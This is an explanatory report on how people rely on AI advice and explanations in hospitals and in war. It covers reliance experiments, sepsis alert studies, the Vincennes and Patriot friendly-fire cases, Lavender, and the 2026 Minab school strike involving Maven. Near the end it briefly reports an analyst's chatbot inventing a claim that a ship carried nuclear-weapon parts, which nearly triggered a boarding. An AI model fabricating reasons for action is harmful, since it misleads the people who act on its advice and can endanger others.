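Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared numbers with written rationales directly. In a preliminary study, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three steps. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8 percent after they saw an explanation. Their confidence stayed level after the answer and rose significantly after the explanation.

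The main comparison had 20 students for each form of support and used two kinds of problem. In the visual puzzles, students chose the missing panel in a pattern. The verbal logic questions came from the American law school admission test. The AI was wrong on four of every ten problems, and an error counted as caught only if the student chose the right answer instead.

| Support | Errors caught, visual puzzles | Errors caught, verbal logic |
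|---|---|---|
| AI's answer with written rationale | 16.2% | 47.5% |
| AI's answer with probabilities | 37.5% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities caught 30 of 80 errors, compared with 13 of 80 in the comparison group. But the differences among the four forms of AI support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between them. The two groups also received answers from different models, so one set of mistakes may have been easier to spot. The probabilities may have helped students doubt the AI's choice. They covered every answer option, so they may also have helped students find the correct one, which a single confidence figure would not do.

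The order reversed on the logic questions, where students with written rationales caught the most errors and were right 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.0 percent for those with probabilities. A reader can check each step of a written argument against the question, which contains all the information needed. The probabilities were also less useful there because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers.

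Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of support depends on the task. Their results fit the idea that prose helps when users can verify it. Users can rarely verify explanations of emergency alerts or target recommendations, because they would have to check the patient or the sky, not just the text. A doctor may also accept a rationale because it looks relevant, as the dermatology physicians did with citations. These problems favour numbers over prose in urgent use, but only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. In the Wuhan experiment, showing students the AI's probabilities did not protect them from wrong advice.

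### What can work within seconds

A user can read a percentage or a short deferral message at a glance. The median participant in the income experiment finished 50 cases and the questionnaires in less than 15 minutes, or under 18 seconds per case. So these aids are quick enough for many emergencies, though nobody has tested them against a deadline, and hurried people may rely more on whatever they see first. Preparing the aids takes much longer, because developers have to measure the system's accuracy on similar cases before anyone uses it, and measure it again when the patients or the enemy change.

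Other correctives, such as warnings about the AI's errors, have to come before the emergency. Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to sort fictitious tissue samples with the help of an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. Students who had read that 20 percent of its recommendations were wrong made errors on 13 percent of those samples, compared with 20 percent for students who had read that 80 percent were correct and 29 percent for students who had read neither. The only significant difference was between the first and last groups, in the second half of the AI-assisted task. In a later experiment by Vicente and Matute, students who received a warning still made more errors with the AI than students who worked without it.

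The wording is easy to change, but knowing that an AI makes errors does not always keep people from being misled. Students who had been told nothing about errors estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22 percent of the time, close to the true 17 percent, yet it had still misled them. They needed to know which samples it got wrong. Training on a system's specific failures would teach people this, much as Wood's combat-dog handler learns when the dog is unreliable.

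General training in AI is not enough to stop flawed recommendations from misleading physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the diagnostic accuracy of the AI-trained physicians described earlier was 73.3 percent with flawed recommendations and 84.9 percent with error-free ones. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't rule out that the course helped somewhat.

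Practice without feedback is unlikely to help either. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 British lay people rate an AI that judged skin lesions and displayed heatmaps. Participants never learned which predictions were right, and over 15 cases their trust did not move closer to the AI's real performance. Only one of the briefings given beforehand reliably affected how well trust matched performance. It showed people that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the AI's prediction and its heatmap, and it affected only their ratings of individual cases, not of the system as a whole.

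A single physician relying on memory can hardly find faults like the false sensitivity labels, so hospitals need to review cases afterwards. They could list all patients by label, treatment and outcome. Such a table of the combined data from the 105 physicians in the first experiment would have shown that about 70 percent of treated patients recovered under either label. Real records are harder to interpret, since doctors do not choose treatments at random and sicker patients may receive more of them. To find false explanations, reviewers would also need a record of the reasons the software displayed, which they could check with the faithfulness tests described earlier.

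## Hospital systems, air-defence accidents and AI targeting in war

Hospitals and armed forces have acted on automated advice in real emergencies for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of the failures closely. The documented faults in the fatal cases below were wrong classifications, outdated records and people's misreadings of correct data. Some of the systems gave no reasons for their advice, and there is no public evidence that a false explanation caused any of the deaths.

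### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Many American hospitals keep their records in software from Epic, which also sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The score crossed the alert threshold in 6,971 of them, or 18 percent. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model flagged 843 of those.

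Share of alerts that were right = 843 / 6,971 = 12 percent

Share of sepsis cases found = 843 / 2,552 = 33 percent

A doctor would therefore have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, the Michigan team found that the daily number of alerts rose by 43 percent early in the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients.

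A later Michigan study bears directly on explanations. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the Epic model on about 77,000 patients. They measured how often it gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not, so that guessing would score 50 percent:

| Scores counted | Sepsis patient ranked higher |
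|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The model appeared accurate mainly after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. The invented sepsis alert in the first section has the same flaw. The health news site STAT reported that the Epic model's original inputs included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. An alert that listed that order as its main reason would at least have shown the doctor that it was based on a colleague's suspicion, whereas one that listed only a fast pulse and a fever would have looked like independent confirmation. STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model to rely less on such orders and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

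Neither Michigan study examined what doctors did with the score. Researchers at Johns Hopkins studied how doctors responded to TREWS, a sepsis alert system they introduced in five hospitals. A doctor who opened an alert saw the patient data behind it and could confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89 percent of alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those, or about a third of all alerts. When they confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when they did not.

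A companion paper by Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) compared deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before treatment. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). All the patients had an alert, so the comparison measures the benefit of a quick response more than that of the software. Clinicians probably confirm the clearest cases soonest, or respond fastest on well-staffed wards, and adjustment may not remove such differences. Because every clinician could see the data behind the alert, the study cannot show whether displaying those data saved lives.

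The Hopkins team also interviewed 20 clinicians who used TREWS. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues report that these clinicians came to trust the system through their own experience, colleagues' endorsement and evidence that it worked, and did not need to understand the model in depth. This fits Wood's argument about the handler of a combat dog, although the views of 20 people who accepted the system are a poor guide to the views of those who ignore it.

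Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch, by contrast, uses a neural network and gives no reasons for its scores. A specialist nurse watches a dashboard that sorts emergency patients by risk, and phones the doctor about those at high risk. *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes how the developers relied on working relationships, regular feedback and respect for doctors' judgment to build trust.

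The doctors still wanted reasons. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020), based on observation of the system's introduction, describes nurses who searched a patient's chart for signs that might explain the score before they called the doctor. This helps because the nurse looks at the patient's record independently, but her explanation of the score is a guess. If she says the patient is high risk because of low blood pressure, and the network had responded to something else, the doctor gets a false explanation even though the software gave none. The Duke papers describe how staff worked with Sepsis Watch but do not measure whether fewer patients died.

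At the University of California San Diego, a model called COMPOSER alerts nurses to possible sepsis, lists the main factors behind its score and gives no prediction when a patient is too unlike those it was trained on. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two emergency departments introduced the model, and estimated that it lowered the in-hospital death rate by 1.9 percentage points. Other changes during those years may have contributed to the drop.

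The strongest evidence comes from a much simpler alert. In a trial published in *JAMA* in December 2024, Arabi and colleagues randomised the order in which 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia switched on electronic sepsis screening. Among 60,055 patients, screening reduced the relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days by about 15 percent. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. A nurse who knows that rule knows why the alert fired and can check all three signs at the bedside within a minute or two. The trial shows that an alert can save lives without a complex model or a separate explanation, but it did not compare the rule with a machine-learning model, so it does not show that simplicity saved the patients.

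There appears to be no public incident report of a misleading explanation from a sepsis system contributing to harm. This is weak evidence of safety, because a hospital reviewing why an antibiotic was given late can see whether an alert fired and when the doctor opened it, but not whether the doctor read or believed the list of factors given for the alert. A doctor misled by an unfaithful list would also have no reason to report it.

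### The *Vincennes* and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system to reconstruct what followed.

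The recordings showed an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at about 380 knots and sending a civilian identification signal. But crew members in the ship's control room reported an Iranian F-14 fighter that was descending and gaining speed. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he first learned that the aircraft was a possible threat.

Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that two human errors led the crew to mistake the airliner for a fighter. First, an operator saw a military signal associated with F-14s and attributed it to the airliner. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the Bandar Abbas airfield as the airliner flew away, and so picked up a military aircraft there. Second, once the crew expected a fighter, some of them reported that the aircraft was descending, though the data showed no descent. The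 investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under stress unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit what they expected.

The display made that easier. Aegis showed altitude as a number on small screens at the operators' consoles, not on the large displays in front of the captain. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember one number and compare it with the next during a gun battle. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report and suggested putting altitude on the large displays.

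Later analysts have proposed a further cause. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474, which changed to 4131 when the ship's system merged its track with that of a nearby frigate. The network then gave 4474 to a distant American attack aircraft that was descending. Fisher and Kingma (2001), in *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters*, describe how someone who asked about 4474 could have received accurate information about the attack aircraft instead of the airliner. This closely resembles the invented air-defence display in the first section, except that the confusion would have arisen between people using the number rather than inside the software.

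The crew, not Aegis, judged the aircraft hostile, so the software had no reasons to give. Wood, who doubts that explanations would have prevented the disaster, is right that nobody needed an account of the software's reasoning. But the crew relied on a single signal and were wrong about where it came from. A display showing the signal's source, which would have explained the evidence rather than a model, could have exposed the mistake, and three minutes would have been enough to read it.

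### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

The Patriot air-defence system classified targets for its crews. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in May 2004. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the jet's flight path met the software's criteria for one. The battery interrogated the aircraft electronically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The battery's crew believed that a missile was heading for them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

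The inquiry found that the criteria were too broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile found around the world, not just the threat that Iraq posed. The crew had learned to recognise generic threats but had little training in spotting false alarms, and the Army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not easily consult others with a wider view of the airspace. The inquiry noted that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

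So the crew received a false classification, and an accurate list of reasons for it might have made them more certain. The list would have included that the object was fast, was descending towards the battery and did not answer identification signals. All of this was true, and it was what drove the label. Kayser and colleagues call this combination of a false classification and an accurate explanation "misleading". The crew needed to learn in training that friendly jets coming home could meet the same criteria.

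On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the events in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Then a headquarters screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready so that the unit could fire if necessary. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers became ready. The crew had also misunderstood what the machine would do next, and a correct explanation of the missile warning would not have revealed it to them.

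The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report published in January 2005. It noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. Even if a system misclassified only one friendly observation in a million, five million observations would produce five false targets. The board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which was designed for heavy missile attacks, and called for more operator control. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the incidents for years, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that nominal human control is not enough if crews lack the expertise to question the machine.

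### Lavender and the Gospel

Evidence on Israel's targeting systems in Gaza is much weaker, because it comes from anonymous officers and brief official statements, not inquiries. The Israeli military has acknowledged using the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and says an analyst reviews each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year and the machine produced 100 in a day.

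In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of the Israeli army's Lavender system in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender rated how likely each man in Gaza was to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army approved its use after a check of several hundred names found it about 90 percent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

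The military disputes this account. It told *The Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Both sides agree that analysts used a system called Lavender, but they disagree about what it did and how carefully people checked the results.

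If the officers' figures were right and applied to everyone on the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked by mistake. Checking every name for 20 seconds would have taken about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one person. The check would have caught women marked in error, but hardly any of the wrongly marked men. The officers said the wrongly marked men included police and rescue workers, relatives of fighters, and men who shared a fighter's name or had a phone that once belonged to a fighter.

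The investigation's sources say that officers did not have to examine why the system had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence. If that is accurate, the danger came from ignoring reasons altogether, and the quality of any reasons on the screen would have made little difference. The investigation does not describe a false explanation. Nobody outside the Israeli military has published the display, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gave reasons at all.

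### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead, including 123 children.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on the school by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the nearly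 finished report until at least 3 November. The account below therefore relies largely on officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The accounts agree most about the data. Gizmodo, citing a *New York Times* account, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the site as military and passed that label to Central Command, which ran the war. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a longer Bloomberg investigation. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and one from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

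The planners apparently never received one of the "ignored warnings" described in press accounts. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Someone who opened the target's file in 2026 would have found nothing to contradict the label.

Accounts of the AI's role have changed. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that AI was an "unlikely" cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same, citing former officers and people familiar with the campaign. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review were telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. Planners had entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target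 lists that had once taken hours now took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though the officials did not know why.

These accounts can all be true. The false label came from people and an old database, and Maven passed it on. But a planner who thinks the software checks for outdated records will assume a record is current if no warning appears. Some clinicians may have made the same mistake when the AI in the selective-prediction experiment deferred to them.

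Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. The first claim may be correct in a narrow sense, since no published account describes Maven malfunctioning. But that leaves open whether the company or the Pentagon made clear to users what the software did not check. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir added functions after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore feasible, at least after the strike.

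Critics also cite Maven's poor object recognition. Air Force Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in Pentagon data published in 2024, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. This is a reason for general caution, but nothing published so far suggests that Maven misread an image of the school.

No public account describes the reason displayed on the screen for choosing the site. Suppose it read "Revolutionary Guard facility, source: Defense Intelligence Agency". That would have been faithful to the system's reasoning but false about the building, like the altitude on the invented air-defence display. It would also have been persuasive, because it came from an official source. Showing the date an analyst last checked the record, or the latest satellite image, beside the label would have given the planner something to question. According to a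 *Washington Post* report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials took the building for an arms depot, and there was at first some confusion about why it was on the target list. If so, even people close to the strike could not readily find the reason.

Torpey also reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the site before the launch. At an assumed ten minutes per target, one person would need about 21 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, while ten people would need about two. Lawfare mainly blames the Pentagon for scrapping its practices for avoiding such mistakes. The United States and Israel chose when to begin the war, so the shortage of time was unlike that faced by the *Vincennes* and Patriot crews. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had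 not done everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that it had committed a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

Outdated records led to civilian deaths before militaries used AI to select targets. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence databases failed to show that the embassy had moved to that site. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster.

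Torpey also describes a near miss in which a special operations analyst's chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship. This comes closer to a false explanation, because the claim gave a fluent but false reason for acting. The AI produced this false statement itself, whereas at Minab it passed on one that people had made.

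### What field records can show

The four military cases differ most in what is known about the screen:

| Case | What the system displayed | Time available | What the users believed | What was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Position, altitude and identification signals | 3 minutes 40 seconds | A fighter was descending to attack | The crew's reading of correct data |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | A label: anti-radiation missile | About 1 minute | A missile was heading for the battery | The classification |
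| Lavender, from 2023 | Not public | About 20 seconds, disputed | The marked men were militants | Reportedly about a tenth of the classifications |
| Minab, 2026 | Not public | Minutes for work that once took hours | The building was military | The database entry |

Records like these include things that experiments leave out. The people involved faced real deaths, and inquiries could trace errors across a whole organisation, to causes such as an unconnected database, a missing radio link or a team cut to one person. The experiments in the earlier sections would not have revealed, for example, that Duke's nurses were coming up with their own reasons for a score.

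But investigators cannot rerun the *Vincennes* engagement with altitude on the large screen, or the Minab planning with a warning beside the label, to see whether the outcome would change. Inquiries also follow disasters, so nobody counts the times when an operator read a reason, doubted it and held fire. Secrecy hides further evidence, so outside records rely largely on press accounts. The machine-written entry in OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that the system's recommendations contributed to the attack, but does not describe what Maven showed its users.

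Tests could close some of these gaps without another disaster. Hospitals could switch the list of factors on and off in randomly chosen wards, as the Saudi trial did with screening, while leaving the alert itself in place. The Pentagon could run Palantir's new checks on the target list as it stood on 27 February to see whether they flag the school and how many genuine targets they also flag.
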